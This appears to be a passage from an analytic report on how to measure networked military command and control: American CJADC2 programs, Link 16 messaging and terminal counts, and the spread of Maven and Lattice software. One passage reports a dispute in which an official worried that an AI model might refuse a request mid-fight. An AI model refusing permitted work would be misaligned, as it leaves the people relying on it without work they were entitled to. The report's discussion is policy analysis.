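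Spending is easier to count than results, but it reveals little about them because it can stay nearly flat whether progress is rapid or absent. The fiscal 2024 budget plan included $1.4 billion for CJADC2, according to *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024), and the Pentagon requested slightly more the following year.

### What became of the services' programs

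Each military department has its own contribution to CJADC2, and these are a little easier to check because they end up in particular units.

The Air Force's program for joint command and control is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that ABMS had not delivered any capabilities by January 2023. The Air Force planned to deliver prototypes in 2024 that would connect the F-35 fighter to command centers, but it had dropped the F-22 from that release. It also promised the first capabilities of a cloud-based system for homeland air defense in 2023 while it was still deciding what they would be, which made it hard to tell whether that deadline had been missed.

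ABMS is now part of a larger effort called the Department of the Air Force Battle Network. The team behind it was still running experiments in June 2026, including one on AI for battle management that Edwards (2026) described in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*. Its budget is unclear from secondary sources. ExecutiveBiz (2026) gives $1.04 billion as the request for fiscal 2027, while HigherGov, a procurement database, gives the same sum for fiscal 2026.

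A change of plan can interrupt a series of milestones, as it may in military space programs. The Space Development Agency had been building a "transport layer" of satellites to carry data between sensors and shooters, in batches called tranches. An outsider could have measured progress by counting tranches. But the budget request for fiscal 2027 omits money for future ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Budget Cuts SDA's Data Transport Funding*. The Space Force wants to move the job to a Space Data Network, whose backbone was called MILNET until recently, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. If Congress agrees, the tranche count will stop even if satellite launches continue under another name.

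The Navy's Project Overmatch has a more useful milestone, the number of carrier strike groups with its networking installed. That number had reached three by March 2024, a year after trials began with a single group (Demarest 2024). The fleet has 11 carriers, so the count gives a rough share of the strike groups equipped. But installation doesn't guarantee that crews can use the equipment. *Anticipating the Future Fight*, an article from DVIDS, the military's own media service, acknowledges that Overmatch products reach ships ahead of the normal acquisition cycle and that a lack of robust training is one of the risks. In April 2025 the Navy's acting chief said Overmatch was essential to linking hundreds of crewed and uncrewed vessels, part of a plan with a 2027 target (DefenseScoop 2025). The uncrewed vessels matter more for automated tasking because they have no crew to refuse an order.

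The Army offers the most detail. Its official contribution to CJADC2, Project Convergence, is a series of experiments. The system the Army now wants to field is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and cloud computing), data, and applications. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published in August, reports a tentative goal of fielding all four layers to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

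One of those 15 formations, the 4th Infantry Division, was due to have the full set in time for a large test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The Army had no schedule naming which units would follow after fiscal 2027. It based its yearly cost estimate on equipping two new units a year. At that pace, 12 of the other 14 would be equipped by the deadline, so the Army would finish only a little late. The first division cost over $1 billion, and GAO found no lifetime cost estimate for the whole effort.

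A system can also be called "fielded" when a unit has received only part of it. In September 2026, III Armored Corps began receiving NGC2 equipment, but only the transport and infrastructure layers, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. The new antennas and servers replace a network that dates from 2004. The layers that would let the corps's staff share data and run common applications are to come later. A tally of units with NGC2 equipment would include this corps, although it does not yet have the software that distinguishes NGC2 from a better radio network.

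The budget has a similar slant. Of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, 89 percent was for transport and infrastructure:

| Layer | Requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transport | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | $1,211 million |
| Applications | $215 million |
| Data | $140 million |

Software costs far less than radios, so a large budget may buy mostly the ability to communicate, while a small contract could change who or what makes the decisions. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported awards totaling $93.6 million for applications. That is less than a tenth of the cost of equipping one division, but these applications are where users would see recommendations and orders.

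After an exercise in early 2026, Army evaluators reported that NGC2 had exchanged data with joint and multinational partners and that its communications had held up. But nobody had stressed the communications to full capacity, and the evaluators left closer study of operations with poor connections to later events. Army leaders called the July test a success, though some of the hardware struggled in the heat. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) appeared on August 4. Sixteen days later, GAO reported that the Army lacked the information to judge whether it could expand the system on time and within its means. Both could be right, since a system can work well in one division before anyone knows whether the Army can afford it in fifteen.

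The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, for a detailed schedule and a life-cycle cost estimate. The Army said that its schedule was no longer a limiting factor and that officials were validating a cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop. GAO listed both recommendations as open in September, which means little because it had published them only a month earlier. The Army's next goals with set dates are to link two divisions through NGC2 by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*) and to equip I Corps, which covers the Pacific, by the end of fiscal 2027. The corps commander said in October that the second date depends on resources outside his control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

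### The metrics ordered in January 2026

The Department of War (2026) ordered something closer to real measurement in its AI strategy, a January 9 memo from the Secretary. The strategy covers military AI in general, but one of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is about AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The Secretary told the digital and AI office to establish metrics of deployment velocity and operational cycle time for the seven projects. Deployment velocity is presumably how fast new tools reach their users. The memo doesn't define operational cycle time, which could mean the time from detecting a target to striking it or the time a team needs to revise its software. The office must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on these two measures.

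None of these figures appears to be public. The speed metrics go into monthly reports to two senior officials, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. Some might appear in the department's annual performance report, which has an unclassified version. In April 2026 the report for 2025 was still "forthcoming", according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

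Even if the department published the usage figures, they would need careful interpretation, because managers whose funding depends on usage have a reason to increase it whether or not the tools help. The memo also says that officials will review the funding of exercises that don't meaningfully include AI, so a rise in the number of exercises with AI after January 2026 would be partly due to that rule.

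A more serious problem with cycle time is that a team can shorten it either by improving the software or by removing an approval step, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. The memo says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", so teams are under pressure to move fast. Anyone worried about automated tasking could learn from a falling cycle time only if they also had a count of the points at which a person still has to act.

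### A target date in Britain

In mid-2025 the British government set a clearer deadline, promising a Digital Targeting Web by 2027 as part of a package worth more than £1 billion. The idea is close to the original American one. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it.

The date gives people a way to judge whether the program is late, which is an improvement on a concept with no end state. But the American record suggests how a government could meet such a deadline without connecting much. A successful trial of a single loop, linking one satellite, one headquarters and one F-35, would probably be enough for a minister to announce that the web exists. That would show that the government had paid for the system and that it had worked at least once. To learn how tightly the force was networked,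 Parliament would have to ask how many sensors and weapons are connected on an ordinary day, how many of those connections run through the same program, and which of them can carry an order that no person has approved.

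## What does the spread of tactical data links show?

The radios that connect aircraft, ships and missile batteries are easier to count than working kill chains, because governments buy them under public contracts. Most published numbers are for Link 16, the main tactical data link of the United States and its allies, which American forces began using in the 1980s. But a count of radios is of little use as a measure of networking unless we also know what messages they can carry and whether those include orders.

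### How Link 16 works

Link 16 lets many units share the same frequencies by having them take turns. Northrop Grumman, which makes data-link equipment, explains the timing in its 2014 guidebook *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking*. Each second has 128 time slots of just under eight milliseconds, and every 12 seconds make up a repeating frame of 1,536 slots. One terminal acts as the time reference, and the others set their clocks by it.

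Before an operation, planners decide which units transmit in which slots. A fighter might get one slot per frame to report its position, while a radar aircraft gets many more. Most assignments recur every 3, 6 or 12 seconds, so a target's last reported position may be several seconds old when the next report arrives. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers three kilometers in 12 seconds. A report that old can still warn a pilot, but it is rarely accurate enough to guide a missile.

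Planners also divide the slots by purpose into network participation groups. Group 7 is for surveillance, group 8 for managing missions and coordinating weapons, and group 9 for controlling aircraft. Other groups carry voice, electronic warfare data or messages for weapons that can receive instructions in flight. Units join only the groups they need, so two units with Link 16 may not receive each other's most important messages.

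Encryption protects both the message and the signal that carries it. The terminal switches among 51 frequencies every 13 microseconds, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A jammer without the key can't follow the pattern and has to spread its power over many frequencies. Different patterns also let several groups of users, called nets, transmit in the same slots at once. The format allows 127 nets, but they start to interfere at around 20 to 30, and planners typically use no more than three to six.

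On Link 11, an older data link, one station controls the network, and the link fails if that station fails. Link 16 has no controlling station, and an established network can run for hours even without its time reference, so its radio traffic is not very concentrated. But every Link 16 unit depends on the same time-slot plan and compatible cryptographic keys, so the people who write the plan and issue the keys may have more power over the network than any unit in it.

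### Which messages carry orders

Link 16 users mostly choose from a fixed catalogue of messages. The numbering has room for 256, and the 2014 guidebook defines about 70, apart from a few series that countries and services can define for themselves. Each message has a number, such as J3.2 for an aircraft track. They fall into four rough categories:

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sharing the picture | J2.2, an aircraft's own position; J3.2, an air track; J3.5, a point or track on land |
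| Reporting on an engagement | J10.2, the status of an engagement; J11.0, a weapon's response to its controller |
| Giving orders | J9.0, a command to engage or change alert state; J12.0, a mission assignment; J12.1, a course to fly; J11.1, a directive to a weapon |
| Running the network | J0.3, an assignment of time slots; J31.1, new encryption keys |

Only the messages in the third row order a unit or weapon to fight. An engagement report can reveal that someone is carrying out such an order. A track report neither gives such an order nor reveals that one is being carried out, even if it leads a commander to attack.

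With Link 16's J12.0 message, a controller can assign a mission and a target to an aircraft, which reports whether it has received the message and will comply. The J12.2 message allows tighter control, including automatic landings on aircraft carriers and bomb releases directed from the ground, according to Northrop Grumman. Link 16 has therefore had a standard format for sending orders for decades, and an automated layer could use it without needing a new one.

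The timing also allows a rough estimate of how many orders could go out. One net has 128 × 60 = 7,680 slots a minute. If a tenth of them carried one mission assignment each, the net could deliver 768 orders a minute, or about 770. This is an upper bound for that share of one net, and it assumes that:

- each assignment fits in one slot and arrives the first time;
- the intended units are receiving on the right net;
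- relays and replies use slots outside the tenth.

If each order took two more slots from the same tenth, one for a relay and one for a reply, the rate would fall to 256 a minute. A slot can hold 3, 6 or 12 data words of 70 bits each, so several short messages might share one, which would raise the rate. Six nets, each with its own sender, could also carry six times as many orders as one.

Even at 256 orders a minute, the network could send orders far faster than a staff could write them. If a day's air operations involved 1,000 sorties and each needed only one message, the air tasking order would take about 72 hours to prepare but four minutes to send. The limit on mass tasking is therefore the work of composing the orders, which software might do, not the radio's capacity.

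A single sender would need an unusually large share of the slots to reach these rates. One slot every three seconds allows 20 orders a minute, so a controller would need about 38 such assignments to send 770. Planners could grant them in advance, and some networks can reassign slots during operations. Anyone with the slot plan could calculate how many units one sender could task in a minute, which would be more informative than the number of terminals, but armed forces don't publish these plans.

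Newer terminals change the calculation less than their makers' figures might suggest. The manufacturer L3Harris (2025) says its terminal can receive four messages in the same slot, up to four times as many as an older one. This helps an aircraft that has to follow several nets, but it doesn't let a controller transmit four times as many orders.

### Counting the terminals

In 2014, Northrop Grumman expected nearly 5,000 platforms (aircraft, ships, ground stations and so on) to have Link 16 by the following year. The best official count since then is of terminals for the Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS), the main family of Link 16 radios. The Department of the Navy's *Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS) December 2021 Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022) reports a total of over 14,800 terminals by March 2022, across US forces and more than 59 foreign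 partners.

The number of countries has barely changed since. The MIDS Program Office's fact sheet, *Multifunctional Information Distribution Systems (MIDS) Program Office* (2025), lists 58 nations and NATO as customers. But existing users are still buying terminals. Taiwan asked for 309 in December 2024, in a package worth an estimated $265 million, according to Deagel's *FMS* (2024). In January 2026 the US Navy ordered hundreds more for American and allied forces under a $248 million contract, according to Seapower's *Data Link Solutions Awarded $248M Navy Contract to Deliver Tactical Radio System* (2026).

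The manufacturers give larger numbers. L3Harris (2026) claims 20,000 Link 16 terminals. It says these and 3,500 radios of another type are on more than 150 platforms, presumably meaning types of aircraft, ship and vehicle. Its competitor Data Link Solutions has delivered over 9,000 systems to more than 50 nations, according to Seapower. The sum of the two, 29,000, isn't a reliable count of terminals in use, because a delivery total includes radios that have since worn out or gone into storage. L3Harris may also include small models that the official MIDS count leaves out.

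The official count has a similar problem. The newer MIDS terminal fits in the same space as the older one, so a crew can swap them without redesigning the aircraft. The government had accepted 5,256 of the newer terminals by March 2022. Many of these may have gone into aircraft that already had Link 16, which would raise the count without connecting any more aircraft.

Some of the allied terminals in the total may also have been unable to join an up-to-date American network. The National Security Agency required new encryption by January 2022, and American forces met the deadline. Almost three years later, the program's priorities still included getting terminals to partner nations so that those nations could meet the requirement (Weaver, 2024, *MIDS Program Overview*).

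### Smaller radios and longer range

Early terminals needed a cabinet on a ship or a bay in an aircraft. Weaver, who managed the MIDS program, lists several smaller models, including a handheld radio for ground troops. A soldier can use it to send a target's position directly to a pilot's display, but someone at the other end still reads the message, as with a fighter.

Radios for weapons are a bigger change. In September 2025 the Navy awarded Collins Aerospace a contract worth up to $939.6 million for a small MIDS radio, as EnvZone's *$939M Contract for Collins Aerospace to Develop and Integrate MIDS* (2025) reports. The radio's name includes the words "Weapons Attritable", and attritable equipment is cheap enough to lose. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* lists a parallel contract for L3Harris with the same ceiling. The first orders totaled about $99 million, so most of the money may never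 be spent. If the Navy does spend it, much of the growth in terminals will be in uncrewed systems.

Link 16 radios also need a line of sight to each other. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SDA Readies for Prime Time with First Operational Satellite Launch*, GP Sandhoo, the head of the Space Development Agency, said they usually reach a couple of hundred miles. He said a satellite relay could carry the signal from Hawaii to Guam. The agency's transport layer is meant to provide this relay. One of its early test satellites has connected to an aircraft carrier at sea, according to Defense Daily's *Space-Based Link 16 Connects to Aircraft Carrier, SDA Says*.

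The operational satellites have had a slow start. The agency launched 42 in September and October 2025, then paused launches to fix hardware and software faults. By March 2026 it was at least three months late in demonstrating laser links between satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use within next 6 months* (2026). A launch of 21 more in July brought the total to 63, half of the 126 planned. Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026) quotes Sandhoo as expecting that launch to go more smoothly. By August, checks on the new satellites were going much faster, according to Defense Daily's *SDA Director Says Constellation’s Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster After Slow Start*.

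Regulators have also held up the tests. Link 16 uses some of the same frequencies as aircraft navigation aids, so the agency needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration to transmit from space over the United States. Approval was already taking longer than expected in March 2024, according to Albon's *Space Development Agency aims to test Link 16 over US this year* (2024). In York Space Systems' *SDA Sees Path Forward to Begin Testing Space Based Link 16 Connectivity* (2025), Sandhoo said it was "really, really close" but gave no date. Meanwhile, the agency tested over allied airspace.

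According to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Space Development Agency Completes Successful Launch of First Tranche 1 Satellites*, the satellites should begin to provide Link 16 to forces in 2027. Until then, a figure such as "half the constellation is in orbit" measures launch progress but not service. A more useful measure would be how many hours a day a ship near Guam could exchange messages with Hawaii.

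### Stealth aircraft and gateways

The most advanced American fighters have their own data links. The F-22 uses the Intra-Flight Data Link to communicate with other F-22s, and the F-35 uses the Multifunction Advanced Data Link. Both signals are hard to detect, whereas a Link 16 transmission can help an enemy find the aircraft. Neither link is directly compatible with the other or with Link 16.

Both aircraft can also carry Link 16. The Air Force received the first of the newer terminals for the F-22 in October 2021, and more than 35 test flights within three months revealed no significant defects, according to the Navy's acquisition report. But a pilot who wants to stay hidden may have to stop the radio from transmitting. A count of terminals would still treat that aircraft as connected, even though it could receive tracks and orders but not reply.

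Gateways fill some of these gaps by translating messages from one link's format to another's. A gateway aboard a high-flying aircraft can also connect units that have mountains or the horizon between them. Translating from Link 16 into the older Link 11 format may lose some detail, because Link 16 messages can carry two to three times as much information.

A gateway can increase both integration and concentration. If ten F-22s can exchange targets with ten F-35s only through one gateway aircraft, that aircraft adds 100 new pairings, all of which are lost if it has to land.

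Link 16 messages can also travel over satellite channels and ordinary computer networks, using a standard called the Joint Range Extension Application Protocol. This lets a headquarters thousands of miles away take part without a Link 16 radio. The terminal count therefore has a serious gap if the concern is one program tasking a large force, because that program might run in a building with no terminal to count.

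### Firing at what another unit sees

With an ordinary track, a ship learns that a missile is coming and then uses its own radar to aim. Tighter integration lets it fire using another unit's radar. This requires more precise and more frequent data than most Link 16 tracks provide, and all the units need to agree closely on their positions and the time.

The Navy does this with its Cooperative Engagement Capability. Ships and radar aircraft exchange their radar measurements rather than finished tracks. Each ship's computer combines all the measurements in the same way, so every ship gets nearly the same picture. A ship can then launch an interceptor at a low-flying missile that is still below the ship's horizon. The Navy's report describes the newest MIDS terminals as "foundational components" of Naval Integrated Fire Control, a related effort that includes carrier aircraft.

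The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects air-defense radars and launchers that used to work only in fixed sets. If three batteries each have one launcher and a radar that can detect the target, IBCS can pair any radar with any launcher, which makes nine kill chains instead of three. A battery that loses its radar can then keep fighting. But all nine chains rely on IBCS for decisions, so a software fault could affect all of them.

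*Tested and Trusted*, a July 2026 press release on WebWire from IBCS developer Northrop Grumman, reports the system's 34th consecutive successful flight test and 44th intercept. In live firings in New Mexico that April, the system connected a Sentinel radar to a new ground-based launcher and separately used another new radar to destroy a target. IBCS is already in operation in Poland.

This is a good record, even allowing for the source. If the 34 tests were independent and resembled combat, a failure rate above about 8 percent would be unlikely. But they probably don't resemble combat very closely, because test crews know roughly when the target will arrive, and a real attack might involve dozens of missiles along with jamming. The tests are strong evidence that IBCS can connect different sensors and weapons, but weaker evidence of how many it could manage at once.

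DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, is more cautious. In its review of fiscal year 2025, it credits the defenses being built on Guam with an "initial ability" to detect and intercept a medium-range ballistic missile. It also found that a long-range radar could pass tracking data to the command system that connects American missile defenses. The office put further details in a classified report, so outsiders can't tell how often such connections fail.

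More tests are under way for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests focused on software and command and control, and that one aim was to validate links between sensors and shooters that may differ from today's. If these links work, they could connect many weapons to the same software, in a mission that may leave only minutes to decide.

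### China's joint data link

China has a joint data link that Western analysts often compare with Link 16, but there seems to be no public count of its terminals. China doesn't publish the kind of contracts and acquisition reports that make the American count possible.

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military have focused more on what the command systems do. Reports from the 2010s described commanders who could issue orders to several units at once while on the move, and units that could adjust quickly using databases and automated command tools. In a way, this is more relevant to how tightly forces are networked than a count of radios. But "several units" might mean three companies or three divisions, and the description doesn't make clear whether people wrote the orders.

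### Who acts on the message

Terminal counts are concrete and change slowly enough to follow over decades. They are a reasonable measure of how many platforms could join a network if everything else worked. But they don't reflect enemy jamming or how well crews know the system. For some functions, such as aircraft control, an operator has to look up the right net number in a separate document and enter it by hand. If the number is wrong, the operator receives nothing useful even though the terminal works.

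A count of terminals doesn't show what happens after an order arrives, which is its most important omission for judging automated tasking. In a fighter, a mission assignment appears on a display and the pilot decides whether to accept it, whereas in an uncrewed aircraft the same message could go straight to the flight computer. Each aircraft adds one terminal to the total, so the count doesn't distinguish between them.

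An auditor with access to the message logs could often tell these cases apart. A pilot needs at least a second or two to read and accept an assignment. If a unit regularly accepts assignments within a tenth of a second, probably no one on board or at a remote console is making the decision.

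## How much of the force works through the same software?

Two headquarters with different radios can still run the same program, and American forces have quickly adopted two such programs since 2024. Maven Smart System, from the data company Palantir, helps staffs find and strike targets. Lattice, from the weapons maker Anduril, underlies the Army's NGC2. Each is a shared software layer, a platform that several services or commands use to see data and run their work. The figures officials release about both are mostly user counts and contract dollars, which are poor measures of how much a force depends on the software.

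### What Maven ties together

CSIS reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has grown significantly since. Maven's image-recognition models mark targets, people check them, and the checked targets appear on one map with the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

Maven does more than an ordinary common operating picture because staff can also use it to take a target from the map through to a strike. Tools built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build new functions without writing code. A disclosure tool tracks what foreigners may see and automatically sends releasable intelligence to partner networks.

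The figure of 179 feeds counts only incoming data sources. A program that only displayed a map could have as many. A former senior defense official made a similar point in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), calling a platform for awareness and a platform for command and control "two fundamentally different things". The official wanted to see which of the two the Pentagon would turn Maven into.

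### From five commands to all of them

Palantir's first large contract for Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

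The number of users has grown even faster. It was reportedly above 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September 22, after the war with Iran had increased demand. Palantir says the user base doubled every six months for more than two years. At that pace, 50,000 users in January would have become about 125,000 by late September. Growth may therefore have slowed slightly, but "over 100,000" is too vague to tell.

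On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the Pentagon until the end of September to make Maven Smart System a program of record, which is a formally approved program with its own line in the budget. His memo contains almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The cornerstone it names is "AI-enabled decision-making", though people sometimes describe the memo as making Maven the cornerstone of CJADC2. It calls for a plan that considers moving Maven into a future CJADC2 program office. The fiscal 2027 budget request also links Maven to CJADC2, with $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing strikes.

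A budget line should give outsiders at least one figure a year, but other information may be getting scarcer. In November 2026 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts were urging the office to publish more, as it had under its old name.

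*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a license that took effect on October 1, anyone assigned to the commands it covers, not just specialists, can get a Maven account on the networks they are allowed to use. The Corps has also required units to use a new app for situation reports, which will run inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop. This requirement may matter more than the wider access, because Marines who have accounts don't have to use them.

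Maven is also spreading beyond the Pentagon. The Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, lists Maven in its latest force design plan among the tools meant to combine sensor data and intelligence (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO completed the purchase of its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. NATO's version may hold different data and apply different rules, but it still adds to vendor concentration because trouble at Palantir could affect both versions even if they never exchanged messages.

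### Three percent or 100 percent

The Pentagon has about 3 million employees, according to Fortune (2025), so Maven's 100,000 users are about 3 percent of them. Counted by combatant command, Maven has reached 100 percent. Neither figure measures the share of military decisions that pass through the software.

Most of the 3 million people in the Pentagon's workforce have no reason to use a targeting program. A better denominator would be the number of people who select, check and approve targets. There seems to be no public figure for this, but it could be quite small. CSIS reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps ran its targeting with a cell of roughly 20 people in exercises with Maven. A hundred such cells could handle targeting for a very large army with only 2,000 accounts, which is 2 percent of Maven's users and less than 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's workforce.

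The numerator has problems too. Maven is expanding into supply, readiness and budget data, which Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, calls "horizontal integration" (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). If the next 50,000 users are mostly logisticians and budget officers, the total will rise by half without any more targeting being done through the software. Mazol also didn't say how often the 100,000 people use it. A spokesperson for Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that Maven is one of several tools there, so even a command that counts as fully covered may do much of its work with other tools.

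The number of systems that Maven replaced would be better evidence of dependence, but officials have given only rough figures. In March 2026 Stanley spoke of eight or nine. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that May, he described analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens" (Stanley, 2026). In September he put the number at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

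"Replaced" could also mean that staff no longer open the old programs or that someone has switched them off. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes Maven as automating tasks that staff used to do on one of these programs, the Command Post Computing Environment, which is a weaker claim than saying the Army has retired it. A headquarters that keeps its old system running can go back to it if Maven fails.

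### The Army's version, on Lattice

Unlike Maven's targeting tools, Lattice mainly keeps data consistent among units whose connections often fail. It does this with a technique called conflict-free replicated data types, which Ryan McLean explains in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. McLean, an Air Force Reserve major, led the Maven Smart System program as it spread to the combatant commands.

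Each unit has its own copy of the data and can change it while out of contact. When the connection returns, the software merges the changes using rules that give the same result whatever order the changes arrive in. If one company has added a minefield to its map and another has added a damaged bridge, both maps end up showing the minefield and the bridge. This design doesn't need a central server, so the loss of any one computer does little harm. But every copy follows the same merging rules, so an error in those rules could affect all of them.

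According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 replaces separate systems for artillery fire, logistics, airspace and other functions with shared data. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the version the Army tested in July had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface built around Lattice.

It is hard to say how many units have the same software. The 4th Infantry Division tested Anduril's data layer, and the 25th tested a rival one from Lockheed Martin. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer and assigned Lockheed to help install Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). I Corps was due to start receiving software in October.

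By the end of the July test, two of the 15 divisions and corps the Army hopes to equip (13 percent) had worked with some version of the data layer. Only one (7 percent) had tested the version the Army chose. Counting III Armored Corps, which has been getting only NGC2's radios and servers, would raise the first figure to 20 percent.

In October the Army awarded Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Only $162.8 million of that, or 9 percent of the maximum, is for the base period, which is mostly about bringing the data layer to I Corps. The rest depends on later decisions.

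Even the division with the full set did not do everything through Lattice. About 10,000 of its soldiers took part in the July exercise and used new drones that were not yet connected to NGC2. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets, which also meant they could carry on if the software failed.

### Who could see what

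In September 2025, an internal Army memo said that an early version of NGC2 should be treated as "very high risk". Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or duties, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). The system also kept no log of what users did and ran some outside applications that the Army had not checked for security.

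The Army did not dispute that the faults had existed. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the service sort through and reduce the vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reports that the Army had resolved the problems by early October. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, while Palantir, a partner on the prototype, said the assessment had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the solution had been to turn on existing Lattice features that the prototype wasn't using, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

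These explanations are plausible for software that was only a few weeks old, and monitoring appears to have improved since then. Axios reports that security teams now scan applications continuously and that, during recent testing, the system automatically isolated one that behaved oddly. This is encouraging evidence about protection against faulty or hostile code, but weaker evidence about permissions, because scanning an application doesn't show what a legitimate user can reach.

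Permissions matter more as more of the force shares the software. When artillery and logistics ran on separate systems, an account stolen from one didn't give access to the other, but on shared software only the permission settings keep them apart. The missing logs would also have been the best source on how people used the system, since they would have recorded who logged in each day and what each person changed.

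### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's Delta system provides the situational awareness part of what these platforms do. It combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map that opens on ordinary laptops and phones. The government formally adopted it in February 2023. An August commentary in RealClearDefense (2026) presents Ukraine's command and control as a lesson for the United States, where each service runs its own tactical network and the connections between them are uneven.

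To test that comparison, an analyst would need the share of Ukrainian brigades that use Delta every day and the share of American brigades that use Maven or NGC2. Ukraine's share might well be higher, since its units are fighting on their own territory and have a strong reason to report what they see. The total number of accounts would be less useful, because one account in a brigade headquarters may serve dozens of people while another goes unused.

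Many Ukrainian gunners plan and direct artillery fire with a separate program, Kropyva, rather than Delta. A brigade can therefore share all its information through Delta but direct much of its fire through other software. Using separate programs adds delay, but it makes it harder for one program to control both the shared battlefield picture and the artillery.

Delta would score lower than Maven on vendor concentration. Volunteers and the defense ministry developed Delta, so no foreign supplier can simply withdraw it. But the ministry's control of the code is also a form of concentration, since a bad update could reach every brigade running the same version.

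### Is there a single data layer now?

The Pentagon assured GAO that it would have no single integration layer, and that is still literally true. Maven and Lattice are different products, the services still run their own networks, and several commands have their own data systems.

There has nonetheless been a lot of consolidation. Maven has spread to all the combatant commands, the Marine Corps has opened it to every echelon of the units covered, and the Army has settled on one data layer after testing two. McLean notes that the Army also combined 75 Palantir contracts into one enterprise agreement worth $10 billion. Even the vendors of the two main layers overlap somewhat, because Palantir was on Anduril's team for the NGC2 prototype.

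Even two separate layers would not necessarily limit how far one program can reach. If Maven could send tracks and orders into Lattice, an automated program in Maven might direct units that have no Maven account. An auditor would still count two layers, so they would also need to know which messages can cross between them and who can authorize the crossing.

### Replacing a supplier

Before Maven became as widespread as it is now, officials from several organizations told GAO that they feared "vendor lock", in which the Pentagon can't change suppliers without substantial cost, rework or inconvenience. They were worried because the digital and AI office was relying on one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO doesn't name the contractor in that passage.

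Replacing one part of a platform can take months. In 2026 the Pentagon began a six-month transition away from Anthropic's Claude, which powered Maven's language tools and was, until recently, the only model authorized for classified work. Anthropic had refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude without its existing limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

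Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) he was alarmed because the software might fail or refuse a request in the middle of a fight, and there was no alternative. Such a refusal could endanger troops. It might also stop an unlawful order, but a company that nobody elected would be making the decision.

Scientific American describes switching from one AI model to another as a complex transition for military personnel. At the start of May, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would provide AI for its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It later planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the formal notice in March.

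The Pentagon now has a choice of language models, but the models still run inside Palantir's platform, Maven. Replacing Maven would probably take much longer than replacing a model, because it contains the connections to data sources and the workflows, and 100,000 people are used to working with it. The former official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the platform on which all others depend, it would "lock them in for a decade".

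### Do open interfaces solve the problem?

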